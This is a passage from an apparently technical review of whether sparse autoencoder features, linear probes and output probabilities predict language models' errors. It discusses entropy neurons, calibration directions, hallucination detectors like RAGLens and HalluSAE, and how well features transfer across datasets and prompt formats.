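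The shared features are more robust, since they predicted errors on questions that weren't used to choose them. It is less clear what they track, because a feature that tracked only entropy could pass both comparisons. The error comparison was meant to hold confidence constant, but "confident" covers a quarter of all answers, and the wrong answers in that quarter probably had somewhat higher entropy than the right ones. Matching each wrong answer with a right answer of equal entropy would remove that difference.

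The clearest result is that some features track uncertainty very closely but are not detectably more active when the model is confidently wrong. A warning based on such a feature would miss those mistakes. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, two models of similar size and one family of SAEs for each, so the balance between the groups could differ when a model writes its answers freely.

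### Shared parts of the network

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *SCIURus*. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models on questions that mostly require recalling facts, and found that the same parts of a model produce both its answers and its uncertainty.

Each model answered every question 32 times. A linear probe then learned to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the question, and its output was treated as the model's confidence. If answers and confidence depend on the same parts of the network, damaging any one of those parts should affect both.

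In one experiment, they erased the embeddings of a question's subject, such as "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" in a question about his religion. They then restored the original activations at one layer and token at a time, and checked how far each restoration brought back the right answer and the probe's confidence. Writing $m$ for the probability of the right answer and $p$ for the probe's output, they predicted equal proportional recovery:

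$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{erased}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{erased}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{erased}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{erased}}}$$

In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$. In another experiment, they disabled whole attention or feed-forward layers one at a time. The change in the probe's output explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy, and it did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

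Both studies could be right, because they examine parts of a model that differ greatly in size. A single layer can have thousands of features, so damaging one layer could affect both uncertainty and accuracy even if different features carried them. The studies also define uncertainty differently. Patel and colleagues used the entropy of the output, while Teplica and colleagues used a probe trained to predict correctness, so it is less surprising that the probe relies on the same layers as correctness.

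Teplica and colleagues also excluded questions from the restoration experiment if the right answer had a probability of 5% or less. This removed the most confident mistakes, such as two models' answers about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. Even among the remaining questions, accuracy and confidence did not always change together. For the question of who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the right answer less likely but raised the probe's confidence.

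### Confidence that a model states in words

Two studies also found that a model's stated confidence is partly separate from its correctness. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model gets a question right and another to predict the confidence it states. Both probes worked in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

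They take this to mean that the model represents the two things separately. But two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions also have a cosine near zero, and two probes with nearly perpendicular directions can still give correlated predictions if the activations along those directions vary together. The cosine also depends on the method and the prompt. Finding the directions by subtracting average activations instead gave cosines of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

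*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides stronger evidence from behaviour. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two question sets, ratings on a verbal scale predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. The models' output probabilities predicted correctness better than the verbal ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

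A feature found by comparing high and low stated confidence could therefore track how likely the model is to stick with an answer. The label "confidence" might then be accurate even if the feature predicts errors poorly.

### Neurons that flatten the output distribution

Researchers have also found parts of a model that change its output entropy directly. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how one kind, known as entropy neurons, works. The explanation depends on what happens after the last layer. An operation called LayerNorm rescales the residual stream vector $x$ to a standard size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns it into a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

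$$p = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\frac{x - \bar{x}}{s(x)}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries and $s(x)$ is their standard deviation. (This leaves out some learned constants.)

In GPT-2 Small, $x$ has 768 dimensions, but $W_U$ maps about a dozen directions almost to zero, so anything a neuron writes along them has almost no direct effect on the scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. When one activates, it makes $x$ longer and so increases $s(x)$. Dividing by a larger $s(x)$ shrinks all the scores together and spreads the probability more evenly.

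For example, scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give the top option a probability of 81%. Dividing all four scores by 1.5 lowers that probability to 65%, but the order of the options stays the same. An entropy neuron can therefore make a model less confident while barely changing its answer.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron at its average activation and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They then repeated the test with $s(x)$ held constant, which removed much of the effect for entropy neurons but made no significant difference for random neurons. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

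Later experiments support the explanation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 with LayerNorm removed. Disabling the three main entropy neurons substantially affected the original models' predictions but had almost no effect on the versions without LayerNorm. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that disabling 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of models' answers on CoQA, a conversational question set, while disabling 50 random neurons made almost no difference.

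These neurons seem to work as a hedge. Stolfo and colleagues found that the main one in GPT-2 Small made correct predictions slightly worse but limited the damage from confident wrong ones. It was especially active on repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of the next word. When they gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row and capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%. Attention heads that detect repeated text help to activate the neuron.

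Such a neuron could respond to repetition without carrying any information about whether the model knows a particular fact. It acts by changing the output probabilities, so output entropy already includes its effect, and measuring its activation separately may add little to a prediction of errors.

### Would these mechanisms earn a readable label?

Entropy neurons are part of the original model, but SAEs contain features that have a similar function. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that fewer than 1% of the features in an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B read mainly from directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. The combined activation of one pair of these features correlated strongly with the model's output entropy. Removing the residual stream's component along the pair's direction lowered the entropy, and this effect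 shrank when Sun and colleagues held the final rescaling constant.

On this evidence, the label "uncertainty" suits the pair better than it suits a feature that activates on reports of unexplained fires. But the usual labelling methods would probably not give the pair that label. Sun and colleagues say that features of this kind are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them. The tokens they promote don't help either, because most are fragments that the model rarely saw in training. A labelling model would have to find a common theme in passages whose only link may be that the next word was hard to predict.

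Two other properties make such features easy to overlook. Three quarters of them are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers often discard features that fire this frequently. Ferrando and colleagues' search for unfamiliar-name features, for instance, excluded any that fired on more than 2% of tokens. Features this active also tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, so someone who looked at only one of the pair would see activity on just half of the scale.

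Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that could easily get a misleading label. These "token frequency" neurons move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens, which a model defaults to when it has little other information. One such neuron in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones. A label based on the tokens it promotes would probably describe rare tokens and omit the effect on confidence.

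In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) describe a mechanism that would be even harder to label. They applied the unembedding matrix after every layer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to see what the model would have answered at that point. On MMLU, accuracy levelled off around layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers, so the model adjusted its confidence after it had largely settled on its answers.

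To capture that adjustment, they took what each of the last three layers adds to the residual stream, scaled each addition to length one, and averaged them:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=29}^{31} \frac{\Delta^{(k)}}{\lVert \Delta^{(k)} \rVert}$$

Adding a small multiple of this "calibration direction" to the residual stream reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The calibration direction was not aligned with the directions that entropy neurons use, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. The method failed on Mistral and Llama 2, which may mean that other models adjust their confidence differently.

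Joshi and colleagues defined the direction by where in the network the change happens, not by any property of the text. If an SAE had a feature for this direction, it might be active to some degree for almost every answer, leaving a labelling model no pattern to describe. The direction also does not detect mistakes. The intervention adds the same vector for every question, so it can correct general overconfidence without any information about which answers are wrong.

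## How do these features compare with linear probes and with the model's own output probabilities?

Output probabilities and linear probes can also predict a model's mistakes with little extra work. The model produces output probabilities with every answer, and output entropy predicted mistakes slightly better than Patel and colleagues' three best SAE features. Training a linear probe takes little more than a set of answers marked right or wrong. In most of the comparisons below, researchers also used marked answers to choose the SAE features, which favours those features, and they read any feature labels only after choosing.

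### Hedging features in GPT-2

*The Confidence Manifold* directly compares features for hedging and uncertainty with a probe. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. The researchers gave GPT-2 a question followed by one of its answers, then correlated each feature in an SAE for the model with whether the answer was right.

A linear probe explained over 35% of the variance in correctness, while the strongest correlation between a feature and correctness was 0.238, which corresponds to only 5.7% of the variance. The features most associated with wrong answers responded to hedging, as a label such as "uncertainty" would suggest, and those most associated with right answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts.

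GPT-2 didn't write any of these answers. The features responded to the dataset's wording, so we can't tell from the correlations whether the features become active before GPT-2 makes its own mistakes. The researchers also looked for the strongest correlations first, and other hedging features in the same SAE may have no link to errors.

The comparison with the probe is not quite fair either. The SAE came from layer 6 of 12, while GPT-2's probes worked best at the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.70 halfway through the model. The paper doesn't state which layer the 35% refers to.

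### How weak features add up

A probe can do well even when every feature is weak, because it combines many small differences. Suppose that a feature's activations follow a bell curve, with the same spread before right answers as before wrong ones, and that the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.58, which is barely better than guessing.

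Adding up the activations of 25 such features makes the gap between the averages 25 times as large. If the features vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum is only five times as large, because variances add and the standard deviation is the square root of their total. The sum therefore separates the groups by 0.3 × 25 / 5 = 1.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.86.

Real features often respond to the same words, so they aren't independent. If every pair has a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the separation for $n$ features is

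$$d_n = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

Even a small correlation makes a large difference. The last column below gives the share of the variance in correctness that the score explains, which is $d_n^2/(d_n^2+4)$ when right and wrong answers are equally common.

| Features combined | Separation | AUROC | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 25, independent | 1.50 | 0.86 | 36% |
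| 25, correlation of 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 14% |
| Unlimited, correlation of 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 18% |

A single feature that explains 2% of the variance is therefore compatible with a probe that explains 36%, which is close to the pattern in GPT-2. The same formulas allow a rough but fairer comparison. GPT-2's best feature, which explains 5.7% of the variance, would have an AUROC of about 0.64, and the probe from the middle of the model, which has an AUROC of 0.70, would explain about 13%. The probe is still better, but by much less than the 35% figure suggests. These conversions are approximate because most SAE activations are zero and don't follow a bell curve.

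The example also shows why a set of SAE features can predict errors well when one feature labelled "uncertainty" does not. A classifier that combines hundreds of features, chosen and weighted using answers marked right or wrong, works much like a linear probe. Its success is not evidence that any one of those features would predict errors on its own.

### Where probes beat output confidence, and where they tie

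*The Confidence Manifold* also found that probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than measures based on the models' outputs. On TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. In the four models used for the comparison, entropy reached only 0.51 to 0.52 and semantic entropy 0.55 to 0.60.

TruthfulQA favours the probes because its questions tend to elicit confident but wrong answers. On more ordinary questions, the probes' advantage almost disappeared. The table shows results for Qwen2-7B. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The activation-based method compares each answer's activation vector with the averages for right and wrong answers, and it performs about as well as a linear probe.

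| Question set | AUROC of P(True) | AUROC from activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The gap on TruthfulQA is so large that it probably reflects a real difference, but its exact size is uncertain. Another comparison in the same paper gives P(True) an AUROC of 0.64 for this model and dataset. The activation method was trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, while P(True) had no training. Each question also comes with both right and wrong answers, so a measure that depends only on the question, as semantic entropy normally does, gives them all the same score.

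*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on answers the models had written themselves. It extracted 19 signals from each model on seven question sets and trained the same kind of linear probe on each signal. When the training and test questions came from the same set, simple probes on activations or attention patterns were hard to beat. Adding output probabilities to the activations reliably improved discrimination, so the two contain partly different information.

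Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, 2026) tested whether adding information from inside a model predicts its errors better than output confidence alone, using nine models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how each layer's feed-forward network changes the residual stream, for example whether successive changes point in the same direction, but did not use an SAE. A probe combined these measurements with the probability of the chosen answer. For each score, they calculated the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over all levels of coverage.

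The combined score had a lower average error rate than confidence alone in 41 of the 45 model and question-set pairs, and was worse by at most 0.2 percentage points in the other four. Recalibrating the confidence scores wouldn't have closed the gap, because this measure depends only on how a score ranks the answers. The gain ranged from less than one percentage point to almost 22. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the average error rate fell from 26.5% to 22.7%, so this model contains information about its MMLU errors beyond what its output confidence provides. It is still unknown whether Patel and colleagues' three features, which come from the same model and benchmark, capture any of that information.

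Probes also need few marked answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, 25 were enough for an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-2, and Srey and colleagues found that most signals reached a useful level with 128 to 256. Choosing a feature by its label takes no marked answers, which is its main practical advantage, but the advantage is small because testing whether the feature works would take about as many as training a probe.

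### Features that point in opposing directions

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, used a method that doesn't depend on what the features mean. The hypothesis is that when a model is uncertain, several competing concepts are active at once, so its active features should point in more strongly opposed directions.

Harshavardhan tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 400 questions from PopQA. At the last token of each question, he took the 50 most active features from layer 10 and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of their decoder directions. The score was the 5th percentile of these similarities, and a lower score means the directions are more opposed. The score predicted whether the model's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token.

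The choice of questions probably affected both figures. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each question, then kept 200 questions whose answers varied a lot and 200 whose answers varied little. Leaving out the questions in between makes the task easier than usual for any measure of uncertainty, and perhaps easiest for output probability, which is closely related to the variation used to select the questions.

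The evidence that opposition tracks uncertainty is also weak. In a separate analysis, based on correlations between feature activations, the two sets of questions differed significantly only at layers 0 and 12. The difference was much more significant at layer 0, but the model has done almost no processing by then, so the wording of the questions may be the cause. Harshavardhan argues that an advantage of the score is that it is interpretable, because a person can look up which features are in opposition. This could help explain a warning without making it more accurate.

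### SAE features in other classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with probes on 113 text classification datasets, under conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. SAE features did better on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset using validation data, including SAE features among the options did not consistently improve results.

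Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, while a single SAE feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features worked well on familiar kinds of prompt but less well on new ones.

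Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report more positive results in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, where SAE features beat classifiers trained on hidden states in safety-related tasks such as detecting toxic text. Such results depend heavily on how the baseline is built, including how it combines activations from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines more chances to outperform SAEs, so their finding is a better guide to what SAEs add.

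All three studies concern properties that a person could usually recognise by reading the text. Errors are harder to recognise, because the text often gives no sign that the answer is wrong. The probe's access to the full activation vector could therefore matter more for detecting errors, but these studies don't show whether it does.

### Detectors built from many features

The strongest results for SAE features come from detectors that combine many of them. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called RAGLens, built to detect claims that a model makes without support from the documents it was given. This error differs from a false answer because an unsupported claim may be true.

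RAGLens records the highest activation of each feature anywhere in the model's answer. It keeps the 1,000 features whose activations contain the most information about whether people had marked the answer as unsupported. It then fits a curve to each feature and adds the results:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsupported})}{1-P(\text{unsupported})} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} g_j(\bar f_j)$$

Here $\bar f_j$ is the highest activation of feature $j$ and $g_j$ is its fitted curve. For answers from two Llama 2 models, the AUROC was 0.84 and 0.90 on the RAGTruth dataset, and 0.88 and 0.86 on the Dolly dataset. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns its own text a lower probability, scored only 0.51 on RAGTruth and 0.68 on Dolly. An earlier type of probe on hidden activations scored between 0.65 and 0.80.

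Xiong and colleagues also ran their method on the smaller model's raw activations, which did about as well as the SAE features when many dimensions were kept. The gain over older probes therefore seems to come mainly from other parts of the method, such as how it pools tokens and fits curves. The SAE helped when the number of inputs was small, because performance fell more slowly with SAE features as the researchers reduced that number. SAE features may therefore concentrate the signal better than the original dimensions do, although a linear probe can use any linear combination of those dimensions.

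One of RAGLens's features resembles one that a person might choose by its label. GPT-5 described it as "unsupported numeric/time specifics" after reading 24 examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was active in phrases such as "at the age of" when the documents gave no age. Xiong and colleagues had already selected the feature for its link to unsupported claims, using the same dataset that the examples came from. It is much narrower than "uncertainty" and would miss an invented name. RAGLens needs the whole answer, so it can flag a claim the model has made but can't be used to decide in advance whether the model should answer.

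Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report even higher figures for factual errors in Gemma 2 9B. They first looked for the layers at which the SAE activations for wrong answers moved furthest from the average for right ones, and settled on layers 23 to 35 out of 42. Within those layers, they scored each feature by how strongly it favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

$$C_i = f_i\, d_i^{\top}(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

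The vectors $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two answers. A positive score means the feature raises the wrong answer's logit relative to the right one's. A logistic regression on the top 100 features predicted whether an answer was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.929 on HaluEval, the dataset used for training, and 0.804 on TriviaQA. The best competing method reached 0.844 on HaluEval and 0.789 on TriviaQA.

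As a control, Chen and colleagues picked 100 features at random from the same layers, and the AUROC was still 0.76 on HaluEval and 0.68 on TriviaQA. The best of the six methods in their comparison that needed no training on marked answers reached only 0.64 on HaluEval. Much of the performance therefore comes from training on marked answers with many features, as in the 25-feature example, and the rest comes from careful selection.

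The complete HalluSAE method's accuracy on HaluEval is 82.8% in one table and 85.6% in another. In a separate test, random features from the same layers gave an AUROC of 0.71 instead of 0.76. The next section covers a later audit that examined HalluSAE's results more closely.

Chen and colleagues also describe four of the top features, none of which is about uncertainty. They link one to answers that wrongly give the year as 1993 and another to mixing up pairs of scientists such as Newton and Einstein. If these descriptions are accurate, the features are signs of particular mistakes.

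### What an SAE leaves out

SAE features also have a built-in disadvantage, which is that an SAE doesn't preserve everything in an activation. The original vector is the sum of the reconstruction and an error:

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ can use both the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the reconstruction error $e$, because $w^{\top}x = w^{\top}\hat{x} + w^{\top}e$. A classifier given only the SAE's features cannot use $e$. In practice, Google DeepMind's team found that probes trained on SAE reconstructions did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations.

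The training objective explains why useful information can end up in $e$. Take the simplest case, where one feature with a direction of length one has to represent a component of size $a$, and nothing else overlaps with it. With an L1 penalty, the SAE chooses the activation $f$ that minimises

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The solution is $f = a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. The SAE therefore discards any component smaller than $\lambda/2$ and shrinks the rest, regardless of how well each predicts errors. It would keep a strong signal for base64 text but lose a faint one that perfectly marked the model's mistakes. An L0 penalty avoids the shrinkage but still removes small components.

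RAGLens gives direct evidence that information is lost in this way. Before the step that sets most activations to zero, each feature's value is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant, the same kind of number a linear probe computes. Xiong and colleagues compared detectors that used the values before and after that step in Llama 3.2 1B. The earlier values gave higher accuracy on all three datasets, by 2 points on RAGTruth, 4 on AggreFact and 12 on TofuEval. People read and label the later values, which are easier to interpret because most of them are zero.

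Enough of the error signal may survive this loss if the signal is strong or spread over many large components. An SAE can also help a classifier when labelled examples are scarce, because a few sparse features are easier to learn from than thousands of dense dimensions. But the SAE adds no information, so a well-trained probe on the full vector has at least as much to work with.

### Dictionaries fitted to failures

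One response is to give the dictionary some information about the model's mistakes. Ficsor and Berend (2025), in *SUE*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that they used to classify text. They learned a sparse dictionary of up to 768 components from the models' final activations, using only inputs that the model had classified correctly. They then scored each component by how much more often it was active for right classifications than chance would predict:

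$$\Phi_k = \log\frac{P(\text{component } k \text{ active, right})}{P(\text{component } k \text{ active})\,P(\text{right})}$$

An input's uncertainty is the negative weighted sum of these scores, where each weight is how active the component is. This works without anyone reading or labelling the components.

Ficsor and Berend measured the average error rate over all levels of coverage, as Eusebi and colleagues did, but subtracted the rate that a perfect ranking would achieve, so a perfect ranking scores zero and lower scores are better. The table gives results for BERT-Base in hundredths. The column for a random ranking, which is not in the paper, gives the expected score, $-a \ln a$, where $a$ is the accuracy.

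| Task | Accuracy | Random ranking | Output confidence | SUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI, round 1 (difficult inference) | 39% | 36.7 | 37.0 | 29.6 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 93% | 6.7 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Twitter (offensive posts) | 90% | 9.5 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| ParaDetox (toxic text) | 97% | 3.0 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

SUE improved most on output confidence on ANLI, where output confidence was no better than a random ranking. The model could hardly do this task, in which guessing among the three options would be right about a third of the time. SUE's advantage on Jigsaw is more impressive because output confidence was already good there. On the other two tasks, SUE did slightly worse than output confidence. The same pattern held for BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Base.

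Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, went further by changing the features themselves to predict when CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would misclassify an image. They first trained an SAE with 49,152 features in the usual way, then trained a small neural network to predict failures from the SAE's activations. Finally, they trained the two together, adding the failure-prediction error to the SAE's normal loss.

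On the image set CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.776 when the network used CLIP's raw activations, 0.821 with the ordinary SAE and 0.939 after the joint training. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.646, 0.702 and 0.814. The ordinary SAE helped, and the joint training then added about twice as much again or more, while the reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 0.0015 to 0.0019. This supports the idea that the standard objective gives too little weight to information about mistakes. However, there was no equivalent of the joint training for the raw activations, and an ordinary trainable layer in place of the SAE might have raised the AUROC as much. Many of the failures also came from images that the researchers had blurred, corrupted or attacked, and such failures may be easier to detect than a language model's confident mistake about a fact.

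Joint training made more features specific to one kind of object, such as acoustic guitars or monarch butterflies, but didn't produce features for doubt. Ma and colleagues found that 703 of the 1,000 features most often active for correctly classified images were specific in this way, compared with 586 for unaltered images that were misclassified. Having fewer specific features active was therefore one sign of failure. Similarly, Gemma's familiar-name feature was inactive for names the model didn't know.

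## Do these features still predict errors when the dataset, wording or answer order changes?

Most of the AUROCs reported so far come from test questions that resemble the ones researchers used to choose the features or train the classifiers. A deployed system would also receive questions on new subjects and prompts in other formats. A feature might predict errors less well on these, because it may only have been responding to the topic or layout of the original questions.

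### Recognising hard topics

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about which country a city is in and gets 20 wrong. It also answers 100 questions about cities' elevations and gets 60 wrong. A feature that fires on every elevation question, and on nothing else, is active for 60 of the 80 wrong answers and 40 of the 120 right ones. For a feature that is simply on or off,

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + P(\text{fires} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{fires} \mid \text{right})\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.75 - 0.33) = 0.71$$

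That is close to the 0.73 of Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature. But on elevation questions alone, this feature's AUROC is 0.5, so it predicts whether the model knows a particular city's elevation no better than chance.

The feature could still be useful. A gate that used it to withhold every answer about elevation would raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, at 50% coverage. This would keep working as long as people asked the same mix of questions and the model stayed equally bad at elevations. If someone asked only about elevations, the gate would block everything, including the 40% of answers that were right. If a developer gave the model an atlas to consult, the gate would still block answers that were now correct. If people began asking about another subject the model was bad at, the feature would not activate.

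The format of a question can also help predict errors. A model that guesses is right about half the time on yes/no questions, but almost never when the answer is a person's name. A feature that recognised yes/no questions would therefore predict errors on a dataset containing both kinds of question.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They gave each question to a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets.

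The highest figure was for ParaRel, a set of short factual questions on which Llama's accuracy varies sharply by subject. Seo and colleagues then divided ParaRel so that the training and test questions shared no subjects. The table compares the text classifier with a small neural network trained on Llama's activations, and with Llama's output probabilities when the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

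| AUROC on ParaRel | Question text | Activations | Output probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same subjects in training and test | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| New subjects in the test | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Much of the network's success on familiar subjects came from recognising them. It still beat the text classifier on new subjects, and by a wider margin than on familiar ones, so Llama's activations contained some information about which questions Llama itself could answer. The output probabilities did no worse on new subjects than on familiar ones, and slightly outperformed the activations on the new ones. They also beat the activations on two of the other three question sets from which Seo and colleagues had removed such clues, though by less than 0.01 on one of them.

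### When difficulty is enough

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained their classifiers on TriviaQA and tested them on other subjects. They used a simple linear probe, which scores a question by its position along the line between the average activations for right and wrong answers. They took the activations at the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

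| Test questions | Question text | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The text classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models tested, so when new questions resemble the training questions, one can predict errors quite well without looking inside the model. On the next four datasets in the table, the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, which makes it the better choice when the subject may change. Neither method was much use on GSM8K, where success depends on several steps of working, most of which the model has yet to do when it reaches the end of the question.

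The variety of the training questions also mattered. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the narrower sets instead of TriviaQA, the directions were mostly unrelated to one another, and many transferred badly. They think these probes had learned clues specific to their own training set. TriviaQA covers many subjects, so it has fewer such clues.

Both studies used full activation vectors, but the problem applies at least as much to SAE features, many of which respond to particular topics. To check whether a feature does more than detect hard questions, researchers can measure its AUROC separately within each topic, or test whether adding it to a text classifier improves predictions on new questions. Few SAE studies include a text classifier. Kazei found that a probe on Qwen's full activations predicted right answers at most about three points better than classifiers that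 used only the question and its category.

### Features found on one dataset

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether single SAE features keep working on other datasets. They studied answerability, or whether the information needed to answer a question is available. Their study is indirect evidence about errors, because a model can get an answerable question wrong or correctly decline an unanswerable one.

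The researchers used a chat version of Gemma 2, with SAEs of about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. They searched for features using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test that pairs each question with a short passage. Half of the questions could be answered from the passage. Without using the features' labels, they selected those whose activation at the last token best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. At layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

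Heindrich and colleagues then applied the same features and probes to four other datasets, with very uneven results:

- **IDK** has passages and questions in the style of SQuAD. A few of the features did as well as the linear probe.
- **Equations** asks for the value of an expression such as "n / v" after giving values for some variables. It is unanswerable if one of the values is missing. Several features and the probe did well at layer 31, but much less well at layer 20.
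- **Celebrities** asks for the age of a well-known actor or of someone with a randomly generated name. Some features did fairly well, while the probe did badly.
- **BoolQ** has yes/no questions about passages. The features that worked on SQuAD did badly here.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features with an accuracy above 80% on every one, so the failure on BoolQ was not due to a lack of suitable features. A search on SQuAD picks out different features, so someone with only SQuAD questions would have had no way to find these.

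"Unanswerable" means something different in each dataset, which is part of the difficulty. In SQuAD, the passage leaves out the fact needed to answer, while in the celebrity questions the model has to recall the fact from memory. BoolQ's unanswerable questions come with a passage from a similar question, so the passage is usually on roughly the right subject. A feature could detect one of these situations and miss the others, and a label such as "missing information" would fit whichever one it detected.

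Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature. The linear probes were also unreliable. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten on different samples of SQuAD questions, and the probes' accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot from sample to sample.

Changing the wording hurt performance much less. Heindrich and colleagues rewrote the SQuAD instructions in five ways, for example by replacing "Passage" and "Question" with "Excerpt" and "Inquiry", and this made little difference to the features or the probe. This was a mild test because the questions themselves stayed the same.

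Patel and colleagues report that their classifier, which predicts errors directly, transferred from MMLU to ARC-Challenge without retraining, but they give no AUROC. Both datasets consist of multiple-choice exam questions, so this is a smaller change than the one from SQuAD to BoolQ.

### An audit with 1.47 million prompts

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) varied the format of multiple-choice questions while keeping their content fixed. They tested the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B on questions from eight datasets, including MMLU, TruthfulQA, HaluEval and a test of medical reasoning. They used three templates, which marked the options as "A.", "(A)" or "A:" and ended with different cues for the answer. They also shuffled the options into up to three new orders, and asked for the letter alone, reasoning followed by the letter, or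 the letter followed by an explanation. Each question therefore had up to 36 forms per model, giving about 1.47 million prompts in all.

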